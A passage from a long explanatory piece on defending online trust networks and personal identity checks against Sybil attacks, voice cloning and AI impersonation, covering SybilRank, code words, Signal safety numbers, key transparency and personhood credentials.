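Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million accounts, using its friendships from August 2011. They inspected 2,000 accounts at the very bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. Samples from the lowest 200,000 suggested that about 90% were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported to the company. They estimated that staff could find around 180,000 fakes in 570 hours by going through the bottom of the list, but would need about 10,300 hours to find as many through user reports.

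Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell quickly to about 50% and then about 10%. Cao and colleagues attributed this to fakes that could rank high because they had many real friends. They could not publish how many fakes SybilRank had missed, because Tuenti considered the figure confidential. The trial therefore shows that SybilRank helped staff decide where to look, but it does not show what share of the false identities SybilRank found.

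Researchers also tested whether honest members are well connected. They measured mixing time, the number of steps a random walk needs before its position is almost independent of where it started. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. But Cao and colleagues cite later studies in which some social networks mixed more slowly than expected. On Tuenti, walks from ordinary accounts mostly needed fewer than 100 steps within their own communities, while walks from known fakes needed many more.

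Slow mixing mainly hurts honest people on the edge of a network. A small town whose residents mostly know one another can look much like a cluster of false identities. SybilRank reduces this problem by choosing trusted accounts in every large community. Cao and colleagues inspected about 100 accounts to do this. They also left very new accounts out of the ranking, because real newcomers have few friends and would have looked fake. Ana can't easily find trusted accounts in every community, since she starts from the people she knows and may not know anyone in that town.

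The assumption that attack edges are scarce held up worse. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) used company data to study fakes on the social network RenRen. According to Cao and colleagues, 70% of the fakes that Yang's team detected had no links to other fakes. Such accounts don't form a cluster, so there is no bottleneck to find. On Tuenti, fakes linked to one another, but people could join only by invitation, so every new fake started with a link to whoever had invited it.

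*Íntegro* (2015) starts from the observation that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social tricks. Its software predicts from users' activity which of them are likely to accept a fake as a friend. It then gives those users' links less weight and, like SybilRank, ranks accounts with a random walk. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a trial at Tuenti, Íntegro's precision (the share of flagged accounts that are really fake) was up to ten times SybilRank's. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been about 10% or less wherever the difference was that large, far below the 90% it reached at the bottom of the list in 2011.

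### When attack edges become cheap

Those attackers befriended people without today's conversational AI. Porcelli cites a test in which judges talked to a person and a program and had to say which was human. When the program had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. In another study he cites, 4,600 participants could not tell whether a person or a language model had written a self-description.

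This is good evidence that AI can pass as an unknown human in conversation, and so can probably start relationships that become attack edges. It is weaker evidence that AI can maintain those relationships for months or persuade someone to sign a key, since none of the participants had to rely on the other party for anything. Porcelli also reports that automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, but that includes programs that collect web pages. More relevantly, Meta estimates that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones, though this doesn't measure how many real friends those accounts have.

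The bounds at least show how much the cost of an attack edge matters. Suppose befriending one honest member takes $10 worth of somebody's time, and AI reduces this to $1. An attacker with the same budget can then form ten times as many attack edges. The table uses Yu and colleagues' figures for a million honest members and assumes that the network accepts all of them.

| Attack edges | False identities under SybilGuard | False identities under SybilLimit | False share of members under SybilLimit |
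|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | no limit | 1,000,000 | 50% |

Each tenfold increase in attack edges lets in ten times as many false identities, until there are too many attack edges for the guarantee to hold. With SybilLimit, an attacker who could afford 10,000 attack edges before the price fell would now have enough false identities to match the honest members in a vote.

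A better algorithm would not change this much. Tran, Li and colleagues describe Gatekeeper in *Improving Social-Network-based Sybil-resilient Node Admission Control*. With k attack edges, Gatekeeper admits on the order of log k false identities per edge. If k rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the total number of false identities admitted grows by a factor of about 13.

All these limits are also per attack edge, so they barely restrict an attacker who gives every false identity real friends of its own. A false account with thirty real friends and no false ones adds thirty attack edges, for which SybilLimit's bound would allow about 300 false identities. In the network, it looks like a person with thirty friends. *Íntegro*'s approach can still help if the people who befriend fakes behave differently from everyone else. That difference will shrink if AI becomes convincing enough to befriend careful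 people too.

Members can respond by counting only links that are harder to obtain. Cao and colleagues suggest running SybilRank only on close relationships, such as those where both people have put each other in their inner circle. An AI would find it harder to become Deniz's close friend than one of her 500 contacts. But leaving out weaker links also removes many connections between communities, so honest members with few close friends become harder to distinguish from false identities.

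## Checking that a familiar person is who they seem

Every trust path starts with somebody Ana already knows. An attacker who can pass as Ben takes over a link that Ana and Ben built over years, so he doesn't need to befriend anyone or invent many false identities. He can then ask Ana for money or get her to accept a new key.

Suppose Ana gets a call from someone who sounds like Ben. He says he dropped his phone in a canal and is calling from a borrowed one, and he asks her to certify a new key tonight.

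### What a voice, a face or a writing style still proves

A familiar voice used to be good evidence, because few people could imitate one and hardly any of them would have gone to the trouble for Ana. A face on a live video call was better evidence, because nobody could fake one in real time. Writing style was weaker evidence, but copying it took samples and patience. Attackers now need very little material. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of speech were enough to produce an 85% match to the speaker's voice.

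*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) measured how often a cloned voice passes for the person it copies. Its 1,290 listeners heard pairs of short recordings and judged whether both came from the same person. The speakers were 100 American public figures, and a commercial program cloned their voices from interviews and podcasts.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | Judged to be the same person |
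|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone similar | 26% |
| A clone of someone similar | 27% |

"Similar" here means the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group. A clone scored only ten points lower than a genuine second recording, so a voice that sounds right is weak evidence against a clone. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that her caller is an impostor, and then decides that he sounds like Ben. These rates would lower that chance to 4% if the only possible impostor were a man with a similar voice, but only to about 9% if the impostor might be using a clone.

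Ana may do better than the listeners in this test because she knows Ben's voice. In 78% of the judgements, the listener did not pick the speaker's name from a list of four, and earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people match familiar voices more accurately. But the listeners who heard a clone of a professor they knew did badly, so Ana shouldn't count on familiarity to help her. Other cloning systems may be more convincing than the one in this test, since clones in Barrington and colleagues' experiment passed for the real speaker about 80% of the time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that their experiment used clones of more than 200 speakers, and that listeners were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a recording was AI-generated.

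Knowing about computers doesn't seem to help people spot cloned voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites three studies in which people with a computing education did no better. Native speakers of the language had an advantage, and one study found that training helped.

Speaker-recognition software is not an obvious remedy. Tang and Groh tested eleven programs, and the one closest to human judgement agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, compared with 73% for the average listener. Several programs matched recordings to speakers with error rates below 2%. But that test labels a clone as the person it copies, so a program that accepts a clone of Ben as Ben is marked correct. Tang and Groh suggest training programs on listeners' judgements instead, so that a bank could reject clones that people would hear as somebody else. Ana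 needs help with the clones that fool people, though, and those would still get through.

Error rates for live video fakes are harder to find. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes fake job applicants whose lips did not quite match their words in online interviews. Some could be heard coughing or sneezing while the video showed them doing neither. Ana should end the call if she notices a mismatch like this, but even if she doesn't, the caller may be someone using better software to impersonate Ben.

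### Imitating how one person writes

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether friends can recognise each other in a text chat. An interrogator chatted for up to ten minutes with someone they knew and a player pretending to be that person. All three discussed a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and then the interrogator had to choose which player was the real one. In ten groups of three people who knew one another well, interrogators chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. Even those who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average.

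The researchers then built a program to imitate the study's lead author. They gave it 434,085 messages from his conversations with 2,949 people, along with a personality test, notes on his writing habits and a short autobiography. For each reply, the program retrieved the 50 most relevant passages from the messages and passed them to a language model, at a cost of about four cents. Twenty of the lead author's friends, who had known him for six years on average, then played without knowing that an AI was involved.

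In ten rounds, interrogators chose between the program and another friend who was imitating the author, and they picked the program in seven. In twenty rounds, they chose between the program and the author himself, and they picked the author in thirteen. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. But they don't show that the program was as convincing as the author, because 13 out of 20 is compatible with interrogators picking the author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

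The friends who recognized the program mostly noticed that it overdid things, such as using too many emojis and repeating a pet phrase. They also noticed that it ignored an insult the author would have answered. The program ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model, and newer ones may well have fewer of these problems.

Ana is easier to fool than the interrogators were, because she has only one Ben in front of her and no particular reason to be suspicious. But she can ask him anything, whereas the game banned personal questions because the researchers expected them to make it trivial. The study is therefore a reason not to rely on style, but it doesn't show how well the program would have stood up to a direct check.

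### How common impersonation is

In the United States, official figures for 2025 mostly concern people who pose as officials or companies. The consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), received more than a million reports of imposter scams, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before. About four in five people who reported one had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). The FBI received 32,424 complaints about government impersonation, with losses of $798 million. In 2024 it received about 17,300, with losses of $405 million, according to GovExec (2026). Adding the two agencies' totals could count some losses twice, since a victim can report to both.

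Many of these scams don't require cloning. The FTC attributes part of the rise in government impersonation to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. The scam most like Ana's call is the "distress" scam, in which the caller mimics a relative or friend in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to it, or about one dollar in every 4,000 that people reported losing to internet crime that year. The true figure must be higher, because some victims never report and others never realise that a voice was fake, but it would have to be many times higher to rival investment fraud. The FBI's comparison tables for older victims have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so they can't yet show whether such calls are becoming more common.

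### Five ways to check

A careful attacker may be in contact with Ana and the real Ben at the same time. He can then pass Ana's questions to Ben and Ben's answers back to her, while each believes they are talking to the other. This defeats some checks that would stop an ordinary impostor.

The simplest check is for Ana to hang up and call Ben on a number she saved before the suspicious call. Seeing Ben's number on an incoming call isn't enough, because callers can forge it. Dialling the number herself cuts out an attacker who was relaying the first call. To answer the new call, the attacker would need Ben's phone or control of Ben's number. Criminals sometimes get that control by persuading a phone company to move a number to their own SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about this in 2025. Ana and Ben exchange no secret that could leak, so she can use the same check again.

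The caller's story about the canal rules out this check, which is itself a reason for suspicion. Ana could ring Ben's sister or a colleague likely to be with him, or wait a day, which would do him little harm if he really has lost his phone.

A code word works even if Ben is calling from a borrowed phone. He and Ana have to agree on it in advance, preferably in person, and remember it without typing it into a message. Ana must not say the word first, even if the caller asks her to prove who she is, because an impostor could learn it and repeat it. A pair of words avoids this problem, because she says "harbour" and he has to answer "spoon". But an impostor on the line with Ana can phone Ben in her cloned voice, say "harbour", and pass his answer back to her. Anyone who overhears or records the exchange also learns both words, so Ana and Ben should choose new ones after every use.

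Reliable figures are hard to find on how many families have a code word or how often one has exposed an impostor. The FTC receives reports of many failed scams, but its headline figures don't show why they failed. The case for code words therefore rests on reasoning about how these calls work and on how little effort code words take.

If Ana and Ben never agreed on a word, she can ask him something only the two of them know. This needs no preparation, but it's easy to choose badly. An attacker can look up the name of Ben's school, and if he has copied Ben's messages, he can search them for last year's birthday present. Something they said to each other on a walk and never wrote down is much safer. The program in Wellyanto and colleagues' study rarely used biographical facts, even when the messages contained them, and one friend recognised the real author because he mentioned a trip they had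 taken together. A program designed to search the messages for answers might do better. A relaying attacker can also pass the question on to Ben, and once Ben has answered it, Ana can't safely use it again.

Encrypted messaging apps offer a check that involves no secret. In Signal, for example, Ana's and Ben's phones each compute a 60-digit "safety number" from the two people's public keys. If an attacker is intercepting their messages, each phone has exchanged keys with him instead of with the other phone, so the two numbers differ. Ana and Ben can compare the numbers by reading out the digits or by scanning a code on each other's screens. They can do this in front of anyone, because the number is useless to a thief.

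As with PGP fingerprints, the comparison fails if the attacker also controls the channel Ana and Ben use to make it. If they read the digits to each other over a phone call that he is relaying in their cloned voices, he can read each of them the number on their own screen, and both will think the numbers match. They should therefore compare numbers in person, or over a channel that he is unlikely to control as well. The number also changes when Ben gets a new phone. The app can warn Ana about the change, but she would see the same warning if a thief had registered Ben's phone number on another phone.

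The strongest preparation is for Ana and Ben to exchange public keys in person, as people do at key-signing meetings, though Ana doesn't need to check Ben's passport because she knows him. Later, when a caller claims to be Ben, she can make up a phrase and ask him to sign it. An impostor can't sign it himself, but he might pass the phrase to Ben and get him to sign it. Ben should therefore sign a full sentence, such as "I am on the phone to Ana about a new key: heron 4471". If he isn't on the phone to her, he will notice something is wrong. The signature reveals nothing about his private key, so he can repeat this as often as he likes. He can't sign anything if he loses his only copy of the private key, and if a thief copies it, he has to revoke it and arrange another meeting.

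### Key transparency

Most people never compare safety numbers. When Ana first writes to Ben, her app downloads his public key from the messaging company and uses it without checking that it is his. A dishonest company, or a hacker or government that controls its servers, could supply a false key and read the messages. Key transparency makes this hard to do without leaving evidence. The company keeps a log of all its users' keys that anyone can check, and it can add entries but not alter or delete old ones.

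It does this with digests, the short summaries that software also computes before signing something. For example, a service might have four users: Ana, Ben, Carla and Deniz. The company computes a digest of each person's entry, then combines Ana's with Ben's and Carla's with Deniz's. It combines the two results into a final digest, which it publishes. Changing any of the four keys would change this final digest.

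When Ana's app asks for Ben's key, the company also sends the digest of Ana's entry and the combined digest for Carla and Deniz. With these, the app can recompute the final digest and check that it matches the published one. The app doesn't need to see the other entries, and for a billion users it would need only about 30 digests. Ben's phone regularly looks up his own entry. If the company has listed a false key for him, his phone will find a key it never created. Further checks confirm that each new version of the log extends the old one, so the company can't insert a false key for an hour and then erase it.

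The company could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log, showing Ana the one with the false key and Ben the one with the real key. To catch this, users or outside auditors have to compare the digests they receive. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using the structure of the social graph (who knows whom) to make it harder to keep two versions.

Sean Lawlor and Kevin Lewi described WhatsApp's log in April 2023. Apple's iMessage also uses a log, for its optional Contact Key Verification feature. *DKVE* (2026), which proposes a decentralised way to validate keys, also cites a description of key transparency by Proton, an encrypted email service.

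These logs expose a false key only after the company has published it, and only if Ben understands the warning. They also don't distinguish Ben from a thief who takes over his number and registers a new phone, because the company then adds the thief's key in the normal way. Ben's old phone might alert him, unless he has lost it. The logs don't cover ordinary phone calls, so they can't help if somebody imitates him on one.

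### People who can't use some of these checks

Many identity checks assume that a person can see a screen and position a camera. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied blind people and people with low vision proving their identity to government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, 11 of them totally blind. Some checks require a selfie, a photograph of a document, or a "liveness" test meant to show that the camera is seeing a real face. Many people could not complete these alone and had to ask relatives or other helpers, who then saw their private information.

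Institutions have made identity checks stricter, partly because of deepfakes. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration stopped verifying identity by phone for many services. People had to verify their identity online, using photographs and uploaded documents, or visit an office, even as the agency was closing dozens of offices. After protests, the agency dropped the visit requirement for several kinds of benefit application.

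Friends can be more flexible in how they check. Ben can speak a code word to someone who can't see, or type it to someone who can't hear, and a screen reader can read out a safety number. Oommen and Sharma cite a survey of 325 blind and low-vision people in twelve countries, who rated fingerprint readers as the most accessible and trusted way to unlock a phone. That suggests many of them could use a check based on signatures if the app works with a screen reader. A code word is a poor choice for someone with memory problems, who may do better with a rule never to send money before calling a particular relative. Some people who have lost their own voice speak through a synthetic one, so Ana shouldn't hang up just because a caller sounds artificial.

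### When the device is genuine but somebody else is using it

Several of these checks test Ben's phone rather than Ben. If a thief takes the phone while it is unlocked, Ana's return call reaches the thief. The safety number is still correct, the transparency log still lists the right key, and the thief may be able to use the phone to sign whatever he wants.

Ben's own software can produce the same result without any crime. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a plugin OpenAI released in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Ben's assistant may therefore have drafted a message that comes from his phone, and neither the safety number nor the log will show this.

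Ana can learn more by combining checks. A return call shows that she has reached Ben's number, and the code word shows that whoever answers knows something Ben was supposed to keep in his head. Together, the two checks would stop most thieves. But if Ben ever typed the word into a message, a thief with the unlocked phone can search for it, and so can an assistant with access to his messages.

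## Proofs of personhood and relationship credentials

Ana's checks on Ben rely on what they already share. She shares nothing with Emre, but for some purposes she doesn't need to know who he is. If he votes in a poll or reviews a seller, she needs to know only that he is a real person who hasn't already voted or left a review under another name. A personhood credential is a digital proof of this. An issuer, such as a government, a company or a club, gives each person at most one, and the holder can show it to websites without revealing who they are.

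*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person no more than one credential, and nobody should be able to trace what the holder does with it or connect the holder's accounts on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. The idea relies on the fact that AI systems at the time could not pass as a person offline or break well-designed cryptography.

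### Enrolling once, joining many websites

Adler and colleagues leave the choice of cryptography open. In a common design, the issuer checks that Emre is a real person and that it hasn't given him a credential before. Some of the evidence has to come from offline, but a passport may be enough because he had to go through offline steps to get it. Emre's phone then generates a long random secret, which the issuer signs in a disguised form without learning what it is. The phone stores the secret and the signature.

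When Emre joins a forum, his phone computes a digest of the secret together with the forum's name. This digest is his pseudonym there. If he applies again, even after a ban, his phone produces the same digest and the forum turns him away. A marketplace has a different name, so his digest there is completely different, and the two websites can't tell that they have a member in common.

The forum still needs evidence that Emre didn't make the pseudonym up, so his phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A game with two balls shows how this is possible. Suppose Ana can't distinguish red from green, and Ben wants to convince her that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben then says whether she swapped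 them. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, Ana can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

Emre's phone does something similar with numbers. In a single message, it proves that he has a secret the issuer signed, and that the pseudonym is the digest of this secret and the forum's name.

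| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Emre has enrolled | Where he uses the credential |
| Forum | Someone with a valid credential wants to join under this pseudonym | His name, his secret or his other accounts |
| Marketplace | The same, with a different pseudonym | Whether he is also on the forum |
| All three together | Nothing more from the credential | Which pseudonyms are his |

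Websites may still recognise Emre in other ways, such as by his network address, his browser or an email address he uses on both.

Losing the phone causes a harder problem. If the issuer signs a new secret for Emre, he gets new pseudonyms everywhere, which don't let him into his old accounts but would let him rejoin a forum that had banned him. A backup of the old secret avoids this, but a thief could steal it. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire, or holders to prove themselves again at intervals, so that a stolen credential doesn't work forever.

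### Where uniqueness comes from

Zero-knowledge proofs let people prove anonymously that they are on a list, but they don't show that each secret belongs to a different person. Somebody first has to build a list in which every entry is a distinct person, which Parity, a blockchain developer working on its own system, treats as a separate engineering problem. The main ways to build such a list use government records, biometrics or people's acquaintances.

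Porcelli proposes a "Clear Human Web", a group of websites that admit a visitor only if a person vouches for them. It would use the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer their residents for free by December 2026. Each wallet holds identification data that must be unique within the issuing country.

Emre's wallet would show these data to a single issuer, which would sign a batch of tokens for him without seeing them, like someone signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. His browser would spend one token each time it started a session on a website. The website could check the signature, but even if it sent the token to the issuer, the issuer couldn't tell whose it was. Ordinary websites would never request data from the wallet themselves, so Porcelli argues that, unlike the issuer, they wouldn't have to register with the authorities.

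If a website accepts tokens from several issuers, and they give each person k₁, k₂, … tokens per period, one person can appear there as at most k₁ + k₂ + … visitors per period. Today's wallets can't enforce this limit. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet generates, and a user can delete that pseudonym and get another with a fresh batch of tokens. A website also can't ban anyone for long, because it can't recognise a returning visitor from a token. Porcelli's eventual version would replace the tokens with zero-knowledge proofs and give each person one lasting pseudonym per website and period. Phones can already compute a suitable type of proof in under a second, but no released wallet supports the pseudonyms.

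World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, instead scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. World said in March 2026 that it had verified nearly 18 million people, and in October that more than 18 million held its "Proof of Human", according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). These figures suggest slow growth, though rounding makes it hard to say how slow. Eighteen million is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required this proof would turn nearly everyone away. World's app also offers weaker checks based on an official document or a selfie.

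World now sells a check for the kind of video call Ana has reason to worry about. Clubic's *World, de Sam Altman, veut protéger les réunions Zoom* says the check compares three images: the one the Orb took at enrolment, a selfie taken during the meeting, and the video the other participants see. If all three match, a badge appears. An impostor using a deepfake of Ben's face should fail, because the impostor's own selfie wouldn't match the video. Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* suggests that a check like this could have helped the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred about $25.6 million after a video meeting in which everyone else was a deepfake. That is plausible, but World's announcement named no bank that uses the product, and neither article gives an error rate. While so few people can get a badge, Ana could also infer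 very little from a missing one.

A person's acquaintances can also serve as evidence of uniqueness. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of such methods, objects that systems based on official documents get their legitimacy from the institutions behind them and leave open the question "Who verifies the verifier?" *verifying identity as a social intersection* starts from the fact that different people know different things about each of us. Emre's parents, for example, know his date of birth. To pass as a second person, he would need another set of people willing to risk their own relationships by vouching for him. This is harder than getting one person to vouch for him, but it becomes easier if AI can befriend people on his behalf.

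In-person events can replace documents and long acquaintance as proof of personhood. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy (2020)* considers "pseudonym parties" as a basis for online voting. Everyone who attends one leaves with exactly one token, and they don't have to give a name or show their face. If all the parties in a region take place at the same time, nobody can collect tokens at two of them. People who are ill, at work or looking after children may not be able to attend, so they would get no token.

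### A trust graph for Linux developers

The Linux Foundation has proposed replacing the kernel's PGP web with a system that combines personhood credentials with vouches between people who know each other. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, the branch of the foundation developing the system, calls it a decentralised trust graph.

In PGP, Deniz certifies Emre's key, so Emre has to collect new signatures if he changes it. In the trust graph, she would instead refer to him by a decentralised identifier, a permanent label that leads to a document listing his current keys and the network address where his software can receive messages. Emre can replace the keys in the document without changing the label.

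When Deniz and Emre connect, each creates an identifier just for this relationship, and their software uses the two identifiers to set up a private channel. They then sign and exchange relationship credentials, which contain both identifiers and state that the two know each other. A credential can expire, and its signer can revoke it. It also needn't appear in any public directory, unlike the PGP signatures that strangers use to find a path of trust to each other.

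A community, such as the kernel project, has its own identifier and can issue membership credentials. A membership credential also counts as a personhood credential if the community ensures that each person gets only one.

Finally, communities can recognise one another's members. Emre could show his kernel membership to another software project, which would decide how much weight to give it. Communities can also form networks with common rules, and a registry lets outsiders check which communities belong. The First Person Cooperative, formed in October 2025, wants to run a global network of this kind.

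*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides the theory for combining personhood credentials with relationship credentials. It first defines the desired security as an "ideal functionality", which describes what a perfectly honest and discreet referee would do if everyone handed over their secrets. The referee would prevent anyone from posing as several people or connecting a person's activities in different settings. The paper then gives practical methods that achieve the same security without a referee, using both kinds of credential and zero-knowledge proofs.

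With a system like this, Emre could prove to a project that three of its members vouch for him, without naming them. He could also prove that they are three different people, which GnuPG's rule can't establish. But the framework relies on trusted authorities to issue the personhood credentials. If an authority gives Ben three of them, he can pass as three people and the proofs will still verify.

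Using several issuers has a similar effect. Adler and colleagues recommend it so that no single issuer becomes too powerful, but it also lets each person hold one credential from each issuer. If a poll accepts credentials from five issuers and can't link those held by the same person, Ben can vote five times. An attacker who wants 1,000 votes would then need help from 200 people instead of 1,000.

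Keeping relationships private also prevents anyone from using a method like SybilRank to look for false identities, because such methods require data on who is connected to whom. The trust graph would therefore depend more heavily on careful issuers.

### The February trial and the Prague meeting

The first public trial took place in February 2026 at a one-day event called the H2H Summit on Human Agency. The 200 attendees used an app from Affinidi, a company helping to build the system. LF Decentralized Trust reports over 650 new connections between people, over 250 connections between people and AI agents, and over 30,000 encrypted messages.

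Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* gives different numbers for the same event, with 251 "peer-to-peer" connections and 148 relationship credentials. The 251 figure is close to the other report's count of connections with AI agents, so one report may have mixed up its categories. If each pair exchanged two credentials, the 148 credentials would cover only 74 relationships. Both sets of figures come from promoters of the technology. Affinidi stresses that the attendees had no training, so the trial is some evidence that newcomers can use the app. Neither report describes anyone trying to cheat, which is what the kernel's developers most need to know about.

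The promoters haven't described the project's status consistently either. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) announced that a session with the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman would explain how the new credentials "are being implemented" to replace the old web. After the session, Affinidi wrote that the system was "still being explored". In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the abstract of a talk scheduled for 7 October in Prague, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) said their demonstration would show that the system was ready for kernel.org to adopt.

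Kernel maintainers were due to review a working version at their summit in Prague the next day. No record of a decision has surfaced, though one may exist, because most published material on the project predates the meeting. An early reaction from developers was lukewarm. When Thorsten Leemhuis posted the foundation's plans on the kernel's social network, one person asked whether this was just PGP's thirty-year-old web of trust. Leemhuis answered that the new system was supposed to solve the old one's problems with automation and scale, but that he hadn't cared enough to look into it deeply.

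Changeable keys and private relationships do distinguish relationship credentials from PGP, but people still have to decide whom to vouch for and what a vouch means. Choudhuri and colleagues intend the credentials to capture reputation as well as real-world interactions, yet two people who tap phones at a conference may mean only that they have met. Unless the credential records which is meant, people will read too much into it, as they did with PGP signatures.

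### Rented credentials and AI agents

The most practical objection to personhood credentials is that people can rent them out. This has already happened with Idena, which verified people by having them take tests at the same time. Porcelli reports that its users' keys ended up rented to "puppeteers". If one credential can open any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. An employer or a violent partner could also force somebody to hand over their credential without paying for it.

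Defenders reply that a limit makes renting expensive. Someone who rents out a credential can give the buyer only the accounts it allows, and may lose the use of them. If people charged $5 each, for example, a thousand false votes would cost $5,000, and the attacker would have to find a thousand willing people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. Inventing a thousand people with AI would cost much less. The reply is strong for product reviews or free trials, where a false identity isn't worth much. It is weaker for an election or a vote over a large sum of money, because the result may be worth far more than $5,000 to the attacker.

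Handing a credential to an AI agent is harder to count as abuse, because some systems encourage it. World lets people delegate their proofs to agents. Adler and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a marketplace can admit Ana's assistant knowing that a real person is behind it, and can suspend her credential if the assistant cheats. Porcelli also accepts delegation, and says his design doesn't distinguish a page a person opened from one their program fetched. So although a credential can limit how many tickets each person buys, it doesn't show Ana whether a human wrote the reply she just received on a forum.

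### Who controls the credentials, and who can't get one

If many websites require a credential, its issuer can decide who takes part in public life online. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes the technology as "constitutional infrastructure" for this reason. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, or a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for its own use. Under Porcelli's proposal, a state could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identification data, though their existing tokens would work until they expired. Websites gain power too, because a banned user can no longer start again with a new account. This helps keep out fraudsters, but it also shuts out people who broke a rule by accident.

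Adler and colleagues suggest audits, open-source software, minimal data storage and a choice of issuers. These measures reduce the risk of surveillance more than the risk of exclusion. An audit can show that an issuer doesn't track people, but it doesn't help a dissident whose application the issuer has refused. A second issuer would help if websites accept its credentials.

Biometric issuers raise a further worry, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. LF Decentralized Trust calls any internet-scale system that needs a biometric database "an invitation to privacy disaster". World says that it encrypts the identities of people it has scanned so that it can't read them. Adler and colleagues report that some governments have nevertheless restricted World's data collection on the grounds that it broke local law, and have since lifted some of those restrictions. They also warn that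 tying a system to a cryptocurrency, as World does, can complicate the financial relationship between issuer and holder.

Requiring official documents for a credential excludes some people before any issuer makes a decision. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity usable for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. An issuer could in principle reach people whom governments have missed by relying on acquaintances or in-person events instead of documents, but it would need to persuade websites that it checks as carefully as a passport office. Until then, it would be fairer to use credentials for extra features than to require them for basic access, as Adler and colleagues suggest.

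### A real person can still cheat

Ana still can't tell from any of this whether Emre will deliver the van. A personhood credential would stop him from opening nineteen more accounts and taking nineteen more deposits after the marketplace had banned him. That helps the marketplace and the people he would have cheated next, but it doesn't help Ana if she is his first victim.

The privacy protections make this harder to fix. Since nobody can connect Emre's accounts, a ban on one marketplace doesn't follow him to the next. He could choose to show his record from elsewhere, but would only if it was good. Adler and colleagues mention a result from economics that may help. When honest people can easily prove something in their favour, others start to distrust those who stay silent. But an honest newcomer has no record to show, and would look the same as a cheat hiding one.

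Relationship credentials are supposed to fill this gap by showing who has worked with Emre and for how long. They make deception slower, but the person behind the backdoor in the Linux tool XZ Utils spent more than two years earning other developers' trust before abusing it. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, said of the proposed system that "it doesn't completely erase it, it just raises the cost". The system may do least to hinder the attackers who worry kernel developers most. A state is the most likely culprit in the XZ case, according to the Linux Foundation's own progress report, and a state can give its agent a genuine passport, a real job and colleagues who will vouch for him.

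## Carrying trust across changes of key and algorithm

Every signature Deniz has collected is tied to one key. If she replaces it, the new key has a different digest, so none of those signatures match it. Her friends' software then handles her new key like a newcomer's, even though they know her as well as before.

When Deniz revokes her old key, this also affects the people she has vouched for. GnuPG counts a signature only if the signer's own key is valid, so Emre loses his only path to Ana. He gets it back once enough people have certified Deniz's new key and she has used it to sign Ana's key.

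PGP lets people replace some keys without collecting new vouches. Other people vouch for Ben's primary key, and he uses it to sign subkeys for everyday work such as signing messages. If a thief copies a subkey, Ben can revoke it and make another. He has to replace the primary key only if he loses it, somebody copies it, or its algorithm becomes unsafe.

In the Linux kernel's web, where a developer must be within five signatures of Torvalds, replacing one well-connected key can break many paths. An expired key has the same effect until its owner publishes an extension and other people's software fetches it. So developers have a reason to keep a key for as long as they can. In a discussion that a developer writing as Foxboron started in December 2025, one participant said that many maintainers hadn't changed their signing keys in more than ten years, and blamed this on tying identity too closely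 to a key. Keeping a key that long preserves the signatures on it but also gives thieves more time to copy it.

### Letting the old key name the new one

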